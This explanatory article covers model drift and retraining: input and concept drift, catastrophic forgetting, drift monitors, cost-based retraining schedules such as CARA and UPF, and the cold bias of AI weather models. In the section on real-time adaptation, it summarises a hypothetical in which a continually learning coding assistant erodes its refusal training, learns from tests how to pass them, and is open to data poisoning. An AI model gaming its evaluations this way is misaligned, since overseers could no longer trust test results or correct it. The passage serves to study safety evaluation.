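# Retraining AI as climate, economies and geopolitics change: the case for real-time adaptation and its costs

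## How a changing world makes a trained model wrong

A machine-learning model is a program that turns inputs into an output using numbers fitted to past examples. A simple sales model, for example, takes tomorrow's temperature and outputs the expected number of sales. The fitted numbers are called parameters, or weights in a neural network, the kind of model behind chatbots. During training, a program compares the model's outputs with known right answers and adjusts the parameters until the errors are small. Developers then usually fix the parameters and use the model on new inputs whose right answers aren't known yet.

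A trained model works only if new cases resemble the ones it learned from, and over time they often stop doing so. Jain and Shenoy (2024), in *Learning the importance of training data under concept drift*, studied this in about 39 million photographs posted on social media over ten years. The task of sorting photos into categories stayed the same, but the photographs changed, and models that were no longer updated became less accurate on later ones. Such a difference between a model's training data and the data it now receives is called a distribution shift. It can develop over decades, as with a warming climate, or within weeks, as in a pandemic.

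### Input drift and concept drift

An imaginary kiosk orders ice cream according to a forecast. Its model, fitted to three summers of sales, predicts sales of ten tubs for every degree above 10°C, so the forecast is 100 tubs at 20°C and 200 at 30°C.

Suppose summers get hotter. Days of 36°C, absent from the training data, now come every July, but at any given temperature people buy as many tubs as they always did. This is input drift, in which the inputs change but the right answer for any given input stays the same. It may be harmless, but it causes errors here if buyers have always stayed indoors above 33°C, because the training data had no days hot enough to show this. The rule then predicts 260 tubs for a day when the kiosk sells 180.

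Suppose instead that a supermarket opens across the road and takes 30% of the kiosk's customers. The weather hasn't changed, but a 20°C day now brings 70 sales instead of 100. This is concept drift, a change in the relation between inputs and the right answer. No amount of data from before the supermarket opened would have prevented the model's error.

*A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation* (Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues, 2013) gives the distinction its usual mathematical form. In this notation, p(X) is how often each input X occurs, and p(y|X) is the probability of each answer y given that input. Their product, p(X, y) = p(X) p(y|X), describes the data as a whole. Input drift changes only p(X), while concept drift changes p(y|X) and may also change p(X). Names vary between fields. The survey calls a change in p(X) "virtual drift", while the glossary of the US Food and Drug Administration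 (FDA) calls it "data drift".

The pace of a change matters as much as its kind. The supermarket's opening is sudden, while a shift in local taste towards frozen yoghurt is gradual. The arrival of schoolchildren each July is recurring, so last July's data is worth keeping. A street festival that sells 300 tubs in a day is an outlier, and the right response is to do nothing, but on the evening itself nobody can tell from the sales figures whether it is a one-off or the start of a lasting change.

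Because of that ambiguity, the modeller has to choose how much history to use. A short window of recent days responds quickly to both real change and noise. This example assumes, for simplicity, that every day is 20°C. Ten days after the supermarket opens, a ten-day average gives the correct 70 tubs, while a thirty-day average still gives 90. Later, the festival raises the ten-day average to 93 but the thirty-day average only to 78.

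### From fresh data to a new design

The simplest response is to update the data a model looks up without changing the model itself. A chatbot with web search can answer questions using this morning's news even if its weights are months old. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article on the news site Transformer, compares such a model to the man in the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and relies on notes.

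A second option is to correct the outputs, which the kiosk owner can do by multiplying every forecast by 0.7. The owner can instead adjust a few coefficients, changing ten tubs per degree to seven. Both methods give the same forecasts in a model this small, but not in a model with dozens of inputs, where adjusting coefficients lets the owner change the effect of temperature without changing the effect of weekends.

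Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller, more specific or more recent dataset, and it can change every weight. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a variant for large networks, needs less computation because developers freeze the original weights and train only a small set of added ones. Training from scratch discards the old weights and fits the model to old and new data together. Retraining means fitting a model again on data that include recent observations, either from scratch or from its existing weights. The most extensive response is to redesign the system. If the supermarket runs promotions at random, a model that uses only temperature cannot reliably predict the kiosk's sales, even after refitting, and it needs the supermarket's prices as a new input.

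At any stage, the operator can also hand the decision from the model to a person or a simpler rule, such as ordering what sold last Saturday. In *A Berkeley View of Systems Challenges for AI*, Stoica, Song and colleagues (2017) recommended building systems that check whether an input looks substantially different from their training data and, if so, take a safe action, such as slowing a self-driving car to a stop or handing control to a person. This fallback gives the operator time to repair the model, provided that the simple rule has been maintained and the person has stayed in practice.

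More extensive responses tend to cost more, and an operator has to weigh that cost against the loss from running an outdated model. The operator also has to decide when to update. Online learning means updating a model repeatedly as new data arrive while the model is in use. Gama and colleagues describe it as a loop. The current model L<sub>t</sub> makes a prediction for input X<sub>t</sub>, and when the true answer y<sub>t</sub> arrives, the system measures the error. It then uses the pair (X<sub>t</sub>, y<sub>t</sub>) to produce the next model, L<sub>t+1</sub>. At some steps the operator may choose to keep the model as it is.

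### Late answers and lost abilities

The weak point of the loop is its middle step, because it depends on feedback that may come late or never. Feedback delay is the time between a model's output and the moment its correctness is known. The kiosk owner counts the takings every night, but a hospital may wait days, weeks or months for the diagnosis that confirms or refutes a prediction. In *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels*, Tan, Shih and colleagues at American Express (2025) note that most methods for detecting concept drift assume that true answers arrive immediately, which in practice they often do not. Gama and colleagues describe an industrial boiler in which the quantity the model estimates never becomes known, so engineers can only reconstruct it approximately from old records.

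The delay in learning true outcomes limits how current any model can be. If the delay is three months, a model that updates every minute still relies on a three-month-old relation between inputs and outcomes.

The other difficulty is catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities or behaviour when a model is trained on new data. Training changes the weights that hold the old abilities, and nothing in the new data penalises losing them. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model, with two million parameters, on four tasks in turn: adding numbers, reversing digits, sorting digits, and adding modulo 1000. As the model learned each new task, its accuracy on the earlier ones collapsed.

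The usual remedy for forgetting is replay, which means mixing old examples into the new training. Marek and colleagues had the model generate its own examples of the earlier tasks before each new round, and in this experiment forgetting disappeared. But replay has a limit. A small model already trained on 17,000 tokens (words or word fragments) of text per parameter could not improve its Spanish without losing English, whereas a model trained on 20 tokens per parameter could. Training fewer weights does not guarantee less forgetting either. When the team specialised a larger model in mathematics, LoRA, a method that trains fewer weights, learned less and forgot more than ordinary fine-tuning.

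*A Deafening Silence* (2026) traces much of the forgetting caused by training on new data to the output weights for words that seldom occur in that data. Changing one setting of the training algorithm for those weights removed between 39% and 68% of the forgetting in seven stable test settings, with models of up to 12 billion parameters.

Forgetting also raises costs in industry. At the manufacturer Bosch, 25 product configurations entered production over five years while older ones kept running, and the machines produced too much sensor data for the company to store it all and retrain repeatedly. Feuerriegel (2026), in *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, found that methods designed to preserve earlier knowledge cut cost-related indicators by more than 40% compared with alternatives that included plain fine-tuning and online learning.

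Some forgetting is useful, however. Jain and Shenoy trained one photo model on all years shuffled together and another month by month in order. The month-by-month model was much less accurate when training ended, because it had forgotten the early years, but its accuracy fell much more slowly over the following years, because it depended less on old photos. Their method keeps all the data and learns how much weight to give each photo based on its content and age. It raised accuracy on later photos by up to 15% in relative terms.

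### Why an input alarm does not measure accuracy

When true answers come late, operators often watch the inputs instead. Software compares recent inputs with a reference sample and raises an alarm when the two differ by more than chance would explain. The kiosk example shows the first gap in this approach. Temperatures look the same after the supermarket opens, so the software raises no alarm even though every forecast is too high. *Time to Retrain?* (2024) states the general rule that detectors that work without true answers cannot find concept drift when the inputs have not changed.

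A monitor can also raise an alarm when the data has changed but the model's performance hasn't fallen. *Interpretable Model Drift Detection* (2025) warns that monitors of a model's inputs are vulnerable to such benign drifts. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) describes an example from a hospital system in Mississauga, Ontario, using 239,235 chest X-rays taken before and after COVID-19 emerged. A detector that combined the images with the model's outputs registered the first wave after some delay, but the model's average score for telling patients with a condition from those without it hardly changed.

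A steady average can hide changes in a model's scores for individual diseases. When the researchers artificially altered the mix of patients in further tests, those scores shifted more than the averages did. The alarm also needed a lot of data. As the share of male patients grew, it never came close to firing with samples of 500 images, but with 4,000 it fired once that share had risen by 40%. A small radiology provider might need months to collect 4,000 X-rays.

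Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, built shifts that could not affect a model's output. The last layer of a chest X-ray classifier computes its scores as z = Wh + b, where h is a list of 1,024 numbers summarising the image and W and b are fixed. Any change δ for which Wδ = 0 alters the summary but leaves every score the same. The team added such changes at three strengths to two public classifiers. A monitor that tracked the summaries raised an alarm in all six cases, while one that tracked the scores never did. Under ordinary alterations such as blur and noise, the size of the shift in the summaries was no better than a guess at the average loss for predicting how much the quality of the model's probabilities would fall. It did better for some other measures of accuracy. Neither classifier met the quality standard the team had set in advance,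 so the experiment tests monitors and not clinical safety.

Kore and colleagues sensibly propose that a hospital use an input alarm to decide when to pay for new expert diagnoses and measure the model's accuracy again. Retraining the model because of the alarm alone would risk making it forget what it learned earlier, even though it may still be working well.

### Learn in real time, or stay fixed and tested?

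The consultancy Gartner popularised the term "adaptive AI" in 2022. Groombridge (2022) listed it in *Gartner Top 10 Strategic Technology Trends for 2023*, and Wiles and Perri (2022) explained it as AI that keeps retraining or otherwise adapts while in use. The argument for such systems is older. It starts from an observation by Stoica and colleagues in 2017 that models made decisions every second or faster, while developers updated them daily, or hourly at best. A car that meets oil on the road would do better to learn immediately from the cars that have just crossed it. The case is stronger in security, because an attacker who finds a weakness in a fixed model can keep exploiting it until the next release.

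Holder, Langley and colleagues (2025), in *Introduction to open-world AI*, argue that sudden change leaves no time to collect a large dataset and retrain, so the system itself has to notice the change and adapt from a few examples. Keeping a model fixed also does not guarantee that it stays safe. Its test results show how it performed under the test conditions, and they provide much less assurance if those conditions no longer hold.

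The evidence that Holder and colleagues report only partly supports the argument for adaptation. From 2019 to 2023, the US defence research agency DARPA ran a programme in which some teams built agents for games such as Monopoly and Minecraft, and other teams secretly changed the rules. Ordinary agents typically performed worse after a change and did not recover. But some agents coped without adapting, because their approach did not depend on the details that had changed. Detecting a change accurately was also not enough to ensure a good response.

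*When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, is the strongest statement of the case against real-time adaptation. When a model's weights are fixed, evaluators test the same model people use, and their results hold until the next version. If the weights change with every conversation, the results soon describe a model that no longer exists. The essay gives the hypothetical example of a coding assistant that learns from users' reactions. People who push back against a refusal often turn out to have a legitimate purpose, so the assistant gradually refuses less, even though nobody has attacked it. Its training to refuse harmful requests is stored in the same weights as everything else it has learned, so later learning can erase that training. Nobody has a reliable way to remove a bad habit from weights the way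 an operator can delete a bad document from a database. Continuous testing doesn't easily solve the problem, because the model may learn from the tests how to pass them. Learning during deployment also exposes the model to data poisoning, in which someone deliberately supplies data that will make it behave badly.

These scenarios are based on reasoning, not measurement, but the central point, that a test result applies only to the weights tested, does not depend on how likely each one is. Developers can still update often if they save each new version as a checkpoint, a copy of the weights that they can test, deploy or restore, and release it only if it passes. The two camps disagree about whether an adequate test fits into the time between updates. For the kiosk, a comparison with last week's sales takes seconds. Experts need far longer to search a general-purpose language model for dangerous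 abilities, so more frequent updates make that search less thorough.

Some designs are meant to confine learning to one part of the system. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests separating stable components, which would hold the safety behaviour, from components that learn in use. Similarly, in Google's Titans architecture, as Transformer describes it, a small memory module updates its weights during use while the main model stays frozen. This is a form of test-time learning, in which a model changes some of its parameters based on the inputs it is processing. Bing Liu, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Chicago, told Transformer that models with several learning systems running in parallel can become very hard to control because, when something goes wrong, "you don't really know who's making the mistakes."

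## Deciding when to retrain: the costs and two algorithms

The staleness cost is the loss from running an out-of-date model instead of a fresh one. The retraining cost is the full cost of an update, from computing to disruption for users. Frequent updates keep the staleness cost low but incur the retraining cost more often. Deciding when to retrain means finding the schedule with the lowest total cost.

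### What an update costs

Computing is the easiest retraining cost to measure because it is billed. *Agent Calibration under Deployment Change* (2026) covers the costs of AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks in several steps. Besides training computation, it counts setup, fixed running costs, serving requests, failures and repairs, and labour for maintenance, labelling and review. *When to retrain a machine learning model* (Regol, Schwinn and colleagues, 2025) adds the work of collecting and cleaning data and the extra risk that comes with any new version.

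Cheaper computing lowers the cost of training runs and automated tests, which in some industries take up most of the time an update needs. *Event-Driven ML Pipeline Orchestration for Manufacturing* (2026) describes a factory system that trains two models for each product on each production line. One simulates the manufacturing process, and the other, the control model, learns inside that simulation to recommend machine settings. The simulator trains for 30 to 60 minutes and is then tested for 10 to 20 minutes. If it passes, the control model trains for one to two hours and then goes through its own test. An update therefore takes between 1 hour 50 minutes and 3 hours 40 minutes, and faster chips would shorten nearly all of it.

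They would do little for the other parts. Cheaper training runs don't help a radiologist label X-rays faster, nor do they speed up an expert's review of a new version or a regulator's approval of it. *Quantifying structural stability of transparent models for general insurance pricing* (2026) notes that frequent model changes may be difficult to implement in insurance because it is so heavily regulated. The paper studies how much a pricing model changes when an insurer retrains it from scratch on updated data. Large changes create problems of their own, since customers may see their premiums change and staff have to explain why.

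The mix of costs varies widely between systems. Regol and colleagues consider it cheap to fine-tune small models, but expensive to retrain large language models, where training itself is costly, and models for high-stakes uses that need extensive validation.

### The simplest schedule

Suppose a model goes out of date at a steady rate. Its staleness cost is zero on the day of an update and grows by an amount d each day. An update costs c, and the operator updates every T days. After t days the model is losing dt a day, so the loss over the whole interval is dT²/2, the area of a triangle with base T and height dT. Adding the cost of one update and dividing by T gives

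average daily cost = c/T + dT/2.

A longer interval makes c/T smaller and dT/2 larger. The total is lowest where its derivative, −c/T² + d/2, equals zero, which happens at

T = √(2c/d).

Suppose an update costs 20,000 euros and the daily loss grows by 100 euros each day (both numbers are invented). The best interval is then √400 = 20 days, with an average total cost of 2,000 euros a day, half for updates and half from staleness. Daily retraining would cost about 20,050 euros a day, nearly all of it for updates. Yearly retraining would cost about 18,300 euros a day, nearly all of it from staleness.

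Under this formula, moderate errors in choosing the interval add little cost. An interval of 10 or 40 days costs 2,500 euros a day, only 25% more than the best interval of 20 days. Because the best interval depends on the square root of the retraining cost, cheaper computing has a limited effect on it. If computing makes up 4,000 of the 20,000 euros, making it free would shorten the best interval only from 20 days to about 18.

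Feedback delay adds a cost that no retraining schedule can remove. A 90-day delay adds 90 × 100 = 9,000 euros to the daily cost at every retraining interval, so the best interval is still 20 days. This operator would gain far more from getting feedback sooner than from a better schedule.

Accuracy alone cannot settle how often to retrain, because if updates cost nothing, the formula always gives the shortest possible interval. *Robust and Reliable AI for Predictive Quality in Semiconductor Materials Manufacturing* (2026) compared several retraining frequencies and suggests that frequent retraining is the best strategy for maintaining accuracy. Retraining every five batches, the most frequent schedule, reduced prediction errors the most, by about 25–30% after sudden shifts and 10–15% under gradual drift. To choose an interval, a manufacturer would still need to know what each update costs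 and what the avoided errors are worth.

Steady decline is a strong assumption, and it fails when change is sudden. Suppose nothing changes for 200 days, and then a competitor's new product makes the same model lose 3,000 euros a day. On the 20-day schedule, the operator has already spent 200,000 euros on ten updates that achieved nothing. The next update may be up to 20 days away, which could cost another 60,000. An operator who noticed the change and updated within two days would lose 6,000 euros and pay for one update. However, two days may not provide enough new data for the model to learn from.

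### CARA: measuring staleness where it matters

An operator can estimate a model's staleness as it develops instead of assuming a rate of decline. *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (Mahadevan and Mathioudakis, 2023) presents the Cost-Aware Retraining Algorithm (CARA), which does this. It is based on the premise that a change in the world matters only if it affects the questions people ask the model. In the paper's example, an estate agency's customers ask only about mansions. If only studio flat prices change, retraining the agency's price model will hardly improve its answers.

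CARA works on data that arrive in batches. Each batch contains new questions, whose answers nobody knows yet, and recent cases with known answers. For each question, the algorithm checks which of the recent cases the current model gets wrong, and it gives more weight to mistakes on similar cases. For a question q, a set of cases D and a model M, the score is

ψ(q, D, M) = (1/|D|) Σ sim(q, x) · ℓ(M, x, y).

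The sum runs over every case in D, where x is the input and y the right answer. The similarity sim(q, x) is close to 1 for inputs much like the question and close to 0 for very different ones. The loss ℓ is 1 if the model gets the case wrong and 0 otherwise. The algorithm then adds up the scores for all the questions in the batch.

A high total alone doesn't justify retraining, because customers may have started asking about houses that were always hard to price. CARA therefore calculates a second total for the same questions, using the older data the model was trained on, and subtracts it from the first to estimate the staleness cost.

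The operator has to express the retraining cost in the same unit, wrong answers. If training takes five seconds and the operator sets the cost at 150, each second counts as 30 wrong answers. The algorithm then tries different decision rules on past batches and keeps the one with the lowest total cost. The paper tests three kinds of rule. CARA-T retrains when the current staleness cost passes a threshold, and CARA-CT retrains when the staleness cost accumulated since the last update passes a threshold. CARA-P retrains at a fixed interval, like the square-root schedule, but finds the interval by trial on past data.

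That trial can give a very different result from the formula. In one artificial dataset, the correct answers flipped every ten batches. When the cost of retraining was low, the best retraining interval was two batches. Above a certain cost, it jumped to ten, matching the interval between flips.

Mahadevan and Mathioudakis tested CARA on three artificial datasets and three real ones. The real datasets involved predicting whether electricity prices in New South Wales would rise or fall, whether flights would be late, and what type of forest covered a piece of land in Colorado. They split each dataset into 100 batches and used the first 25 to choose the decision rule. The benchmark was an "oracle" that finds the lowest-cost retraining schedule in hindsight. They also compared CARA with never retraining and with two standard drift detectors, ADWIN (which compares older data with newer data) and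 DDM (which tracks the model's error rate). Both trigger retraining whenever they detect a change.

The table gives averages over a range of retraining costs. "Extra cost" is the amount above the oracle's total.

| Task and measure | CARA-T | Never retrain | ADWIN | DDM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity: extra cost | 8% | 17% | 286% | 157% |
| Electricity: retrainings | 2.4 | 0 | 20.0 | 11.6 |
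| Electricity: accuracy | 68% | 64% | 72% | 73% |
| Flights: extra cost | 6% | 141% | 86% | 100% |
| Flights: retrainings | 27.7 | 0 | 24.0 | 10.6 |
| Flights: accuracy | 60% | 54% | 62% | 60% |
| Forest: extra cost | 26% | 189% | 74% | 57% |
| Forest: retrainings | 16.6 | 0 | 43.2 | 26.0 |
| Forest: accuracy | 66% | 53% | 80% | 76% |

The paper's abstract reports better accuracy than the drift detectors with fewer retrainings, but these averages do not support that. ADWIN was more accurate than CARA-T on all three tasks, and on the flight data CARA-T retrained more often than either detector. CARA-T did achieve a much lower total cost, but this result needs some caution because the total relies on CARA's own estimate of staleness, the quantity the algorithm minimises. On the forest data, ADWIN was more accurate (80%) than the oracle (76%).

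A much simpler rule did almost as well. It retrains whenever the current staleness cost exceeds the retraining cost, with no threshold learned from past data. On all three real tasks, its extra cost was within three percentage points of CARA-T's. Most of the saving on these tasks seems to come simply from comparing the two costs, which the drift detectors don't do.

When retraining was expensive, a few badly timed updates left CARA well short of the oracle. Its results also depended heavily on the type of model. The main tests used random forests, which combine many decision trees. With logistic regression, a simpler model that fitted the data poorly, CARA-T's extra cost on the electricity data rose from 8% to 1,032%. CARA is also a poor fit for a hospital that waits months for a diagnosis, because it needs recent cases with known answers in every batch.

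### Forecasting how fast a model will decline

CARA reacts to staleness that has already appeared. Regol and colleagues try to predict it, including for models that nobody has trained yet. They measure the total cost of a schedule as

α × (number of retrainings) + (sum of the error rates in all periods).

The ratio α is c/(eN), where c is the cost of one retraining, e is the cost of one error and N is the number of predictions in each period. If retraining costs 20,000 euros, an error costs 10 euros and the model makes 10,000 predictions a month, α is 0.2. Retraining then pays for itself if it lowers the error rate by 20 percentage points for one month, or by 2 points for ten months.

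Their method, the Uncertainty-Performance Forecaster (UPF), starts with the models and data that the operator already has, usually no more than 10 to 20 of each. It tests each old model on data from its own period and every later period, then records the error rates in a table to show how the error of models trained at different times changes on newer data.

UPF then fits a simple linear model to this table. The inputs are the periods of the training and test data, the gap between them and a summary of how the data have shifted. The model can then estimate the missing entries, such as the error rate next June of a model trained next March. Because the table has so few examples, the forecasts are rough, so UPF treats each one as a range of possible error rates, each with a probability.

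For each new period, UPF estimates the range of total future costs if the operator retrains now and if the operator keeps the current model, allowing for later retrainings in both cases. For each option, it then takes a pessimistic figure, the cost that the forecast gives a 95% chance of staying within, and recommends retraining only if the figure for retraining is lower. After each period, it adds the new results to the table and refits the forecast.

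An invented example shows why the pessimistic figure matters. Four periods remain and α is 0.2. The forecast error rates are 30%, 33%, 36% and 39% for the current model, and 25%, 27%, 29% and 31% for a new one. The current model's error rates add up to 1.38. The new model's add up to 1.12, or 1.32 with α included for retraining, so retraining looks slightly better. But the operator has never seen the new model perform, so its forecast may be less certain. In that case its pessimistic figure might be 1.50, against 1.45 for the current model, and UPF would wait.

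Regol and colleagues also prove that the best schedule over T periods contains at most T − √(α/L) retrainings, where α is the retraining cost and L is the most that one period's fresher training data can change a model's error rate. With eight periods, L = 0.01 and α = 0.9, the result is below zero, so the operator should not retrain at all. With α = 0.1, the limit is four. As in the simplest schedule, the limit depends on the square root of the ratio of the retraining cost to the speed at which models age.

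The team tested UPF on seven datasets. Five were real: electricity prices, flight delays, genuine and fake Yelp reviews, critics' reviews of video games, and wildlife photographs. Two were artificial, one with input drift and one with concept drift. The team compared UPF with the three versions of CARA and three drift detectors, each at two levels of sensitivity. The score combined the total cost over ten values of α, ranging from free retraining to the point where even an oracle would never retrain.

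UPF had the lowest cost on six of the seven datasets, though the abstract says it did better "consistently" on all seven. The exception was the flight data, where CARA-T's cost was about 0.5% lower. UPF beat the next best method by 18% on the wildlife photographs, 5% on electricity prices and less than 0.1% on the Yelp reviews.

On the electricity data, UPF retrained too rarely when the retraining cost was low (α = 0.1). It retrained 2.5 times on average and reached 75% accuracy, while the oracle retrained 5.6 times and reached 83%. CARA-T retrained even less, 0.33 times on average. When the retraining cost was high (α = 0.9), UPF almost never retrained, and its cost of 2.69 nearly matched the oracle's 2.68.

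Comparisons like these don't separate how often a method retrains from how well it times each update. In the CARA tests, ADWIN retrained on the electricity data about eight times as often as CARA-T, so it would have cost more even with good timing. *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining* (2026) controls for this with a fixed schedule that has as many updates as the method under test, so any remaining difference comes from timing.

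### The number the operator has to supply

Both algorithms require the user to supply the cost of retraining relative to the cost of errors. An online shop may know what a wrong sales forecast costs, but a hospital can hardly put a price on a missed diagnosis. Even the cost of an update is hard to estimate if the staff who approve updates also do other work.

Regol and colleagues separately tested wrong values of α and found no significant effect on performance. The square-root schedule suggests why small mistakes do little harm. If the operator's estimate of c/d is four times too high, the interval doubles and the average cost rises by 25%. If the estimate is 100 times too high, however, the operator in the earlier illustration retrains every 200 days instead of every 20, and pays 10,100 euros a day instead of 2,000.

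Using a single ratio also assumes that the cost is the same for every error and the same for every update. The CARA experiments kept the retraining cost fixed, and Mahadevan and Mathioudakis list a changing cost as future work. In practice, an update during a crisis may need extra labelling and more careful review just when errors cost the most.

Both methods also choose only between retraining and keeping the current model. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback* (2026) adds two options, alerting a person and restoring an earlier version, each with its own cost. These options matter most when an event is unlike anything in the past data, because neither CARA's thresholds nor UPF's forecasts will have been fitted to it.

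### Dividing a training budget after a sudden change

After a sudden change, an operator with a fixed budget must also choose between training heavily at once and waiting to see whether the change lasts. Beytur, de Veciana and colleagues show in *Optimal Resource Allocation for ML Model Training and Deployment under Concept Drift* that the better choice depends on how long new conditions tend to last.

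In their model, the world stays in one state for a random time Y and then jumps to another. Each jump makes the AI model worse, and training then reduces its loss, quickly at first and more slowly later. The provider can train at any speed up to a maximum, but its average spending must stay within the budget. The mean residual life, E[Y − t | Y > t], determines when to train. It is how much longer a state will last on average, given that it has already lasted for a time t.

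Suppose the kiosk's competitor runs promotions that always last 30 days. After 20 days only 10 remain, so the mean residual life falls over time. An update made on day 20 is useful for only a third as long as one made on the first day. Beytur and colleagues prove that in such cases the provider should train at full speed from the start, stop at a set time and save the rest of the budget for the next change. This holds for any loss curve that falls with training and flattens out. Spreading training evenly over time, as a fixed schedule does, is therefore not the best use of the budget.

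In the opposite case, which is also common, the mean residual life rises over time. Most odd days at the kiosk come from a festival or a broken freezer and are soon over, but if sales have been low for two weeks, the cause is probably the new supermarket, which will be there for years. The best policy is to wait at first, so that the owner doesn't spend the budget on changes that are about to disappear.

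In simulations, training at full speed straight after each change cut the average loss by up to 71.8% compared with spending the same budget evenly. In these simulations, how long a state had lasted did not affect how much longer it was likely to last. The team also studied a provider that can send only a limited number of new versions to its users' devices. Well-chosen release times cut the average loss by up to 43.3% compared with evenly spaced releases, although the gain was smaller for some patterns of change.

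These figures come from simulated changes and an assumed learning curve. The theory also assumes that a detector reports every change, but detectors can miss changes or report them late. New data may also be scarcer than computing power. Beytur and colleagues allow for this by treating faster data collection, such as paying more people to label examples, as another way to spend the budget.

Even a well-timed decision to retrain takes effect only after the new model is trained and released. *When to Retrain* (2026) includes this delay in its experiments, which use streams of 10,000 steps and a limit of 5, 10 or 20 retrainings. Training and releasing an update takes from 3 steps in the fastest case to 2,050 in the slowest, where the old model handles about a fifth of the stream while its replacement is being prepared.

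### Cheaper or better updates

Scheduling methods take the cost and quality of an update as given, but a company can change both by updating differently. In Feuerriegel's Bosch study, for example, cost-related indicators were more than 40% lower for methods that preserve earlier knowledge. The study also tested methods that adapt a model to data from a new setting, and a separate model for each product configuration. It combined the predictions with robust optimisation, which chooses actions that still work reasonably well when a forecast is wrong.

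The savings are in machine maintenance, not in the computing or labour of updating models. The study therefore shows that how a company updates its models can affect the cost of their mistakes, but it doesn't show how often to update. The case for these methods also depends on Bosch having too much sensor data to keep. A smaller manufacturer that can store its full history would need to compare these methods with full retraining before expecting a similar saving.

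## AI weather models in a warming climate

Forecasters can check a forecast within a day of the date it covers, so feedback delay is hardly a problem in weather forecasting. The climate also changes slowly enough for yearly updates to keep up. Even so, several AI weather models produce temperatures typical of an earlier climate. Researchers also disagree about whether such models can forecast weather more extreme than any in their training data.

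Traditional forecasts come from physics-based models, which solve equations for the motion and heating of air. An AI weather model learns instead from a reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather that uses a physics-based model to combine scattered observations into a complete global record. Most developers use ERA5, the reanalysis of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), usually with data from 1979 onwards. It gives temperature, wind, humidity and other quantities at points on a grid.

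During training, the model receives the state of the atmosphere at one moment, often with the state just before it, and predicts the change over the next step, typically six hours. Beucler, Neelin and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Pathways from Weather to Climate*, write this as

x̂<sub>t+Δt</sub> = x<sub>t</sub> + f(x<sub>t</sub>, x<sub>t−Δt</sub>, …),

where x is the state, Δt the time step and f the learned function. The next state in ERA5 serves as the right answer. To forecast nine days ahead, the finished model starts from the latest estimate of the real atmosphere and repeats the six-hour step 36 times, using each output as the next input.

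If every year counts equally in training, the average training year is the midpoint of the record. Huawei trained its Pangu-Weather model on 1979–2017, so its average training year is 1998, about 25 years before the early 2020s. Retraining on the full record hardly closes this gap, because each added year moves the midpoint by only six months. If the model were trained on 1979–2024, its average training year would still be more than 23 years behind 2025, and the gap would keep growing by six months a year even if Huawei retrained every January.

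Most of this change is input drift. Air at a given temperature, pressure and humidity behaves much as it did in 1985, but warm states now occur more often. A small part is concept drift. Carbon dioxide slows the loss of heat to space, so the same atmospheric state now develops slightly differently. A model that doesn't take the carbon dioxide level as an input cannot directly account for this.

### Winters from 15 to 20 years ago

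Landsberg and Barnes (2025), in *Forecasting the Future with Yesterday's Climate*, looked for signs of the older climate in AI forecasts of winter land temperature. They compared forecasts from Pangu-Weather and NVIDIA's FourCastNet (trained on data from 1979–2015) with ERA5 over five December-to-February winters, from December 2020 to February 2025. They excluded Antarctica and Greenland.

On average, FourCastNet's forecasts were too cold by 0.35°C two days ahead and 0.45°C nine days ahead, and Pangu-Weather's were too cold by 0.26°C and 0.07°C at the same lead times. To express these errors in years, Landsberg and Barnes searched ERA5 for the five-year period whose winter temperatures were closest to the forecasts. That period was generally 15 to 20 years before the one being forecast, and 20 to 25 years before it in the eastern United States.

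These errors are small for a single forecast, and Pangu-Weather's nine-day average was almost right. But a consistent error matters to anyone who adds up many forecasts, such as a gas supplier estimating a winter's demand. The error is also avoidable in principle, since simply predicting that the temperature in nine days will be the same as today's gave averages that matched 2020–2025. The starting data already reflect today's climate, but the model's learned steps move the forecast back towards the climate of the past.

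The error was larger for the hottest days. Nine days ahead, the hottest tenth of forecast temperatures was 0.91°C too cold in FourCastNet and 0.34°C too cold in Pangu-Weather. The coldest tenth showed almost no error in FourCastNet and was 0.12°C too warm in Pangu-Weather. Landsberg and Barnes suggest that the models had too few hot examples. In the training data, temperatures at least as cold as the coldest tenth of 2020–2025 are two to three times as common as temperatures at least as hot as the hottest tenth.

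An earlier experiment by Rackow and colleagues, which Landsberg and Barnes describe, supports the idea that forecasts are pulled towards the training average. Forecasts from three AI weather models were generally too warm when they started from the climate of 1955, slightly too cold for 2023 and much too cold for a simulated 2049. But a constant difference between datasets could explain part of the error in the five-winter comparison, because its forecasts started from the US weather service's estimate of the atmosphere, while the training data and the reference came from ERA5.

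### Why carbon dioxide levels did not remove the bias

An obvious remedy is to add the carbon dioxide level to the model's inputs, as the Allen Institute for AI did in ACE2. ACE2 is a climate model that simulates decades at a time and is designed to get long-term averages right, not the weather on a particular day. It simulates only the atmosphere, so users supply sea surface temperatures.

Landsberg and Barnes tested ACE2 on 1996–2010, a period missing from its training data, which covered 1940–1995, 2011–2019 and 2021–2022. Over land in winter, ACE2 was 0.35°C too cold, and its temperatures again resembled those of 15 to 20 years earlier, or about 30 years earlier in the eastern United States. ACE2 had this cold bias even though it did not have to extrapolate, since its training data included both the lower carbon dioxide levels before 1996 and the higher ones after 2010.

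Unlike the two weather models, ACE2 made larger errors on the coldest days than on the hottest. Its cold bias relative to ERA5 was largest in North America, Europe and Russia, and its error was smaller in summer. The climate has changed most since the mid-twentieth century in those regions, on the coldest days and outside summer, so the error is again largest where the training climate differs most from the one the model has to simulate.

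The effect of carbon dioxide is hard for a model to learn from the historical record. Carbon dioxide and sea surface temperatures have risen together, so a model can fit the past by attributing the warming to either. Because carbon dioxide has risen steadily, its level also indicates the date. Henn, Bretherton and colleagues (2026) warn in *AIMIP Phase 1* that a model can use this to learn when individual events happened, such as a major El Niño, a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific. The training objective provides little information about the effect of carbon dioxide, because it measures errors over a few days at most, and extra carbon dioxide has only a small effect in that time.

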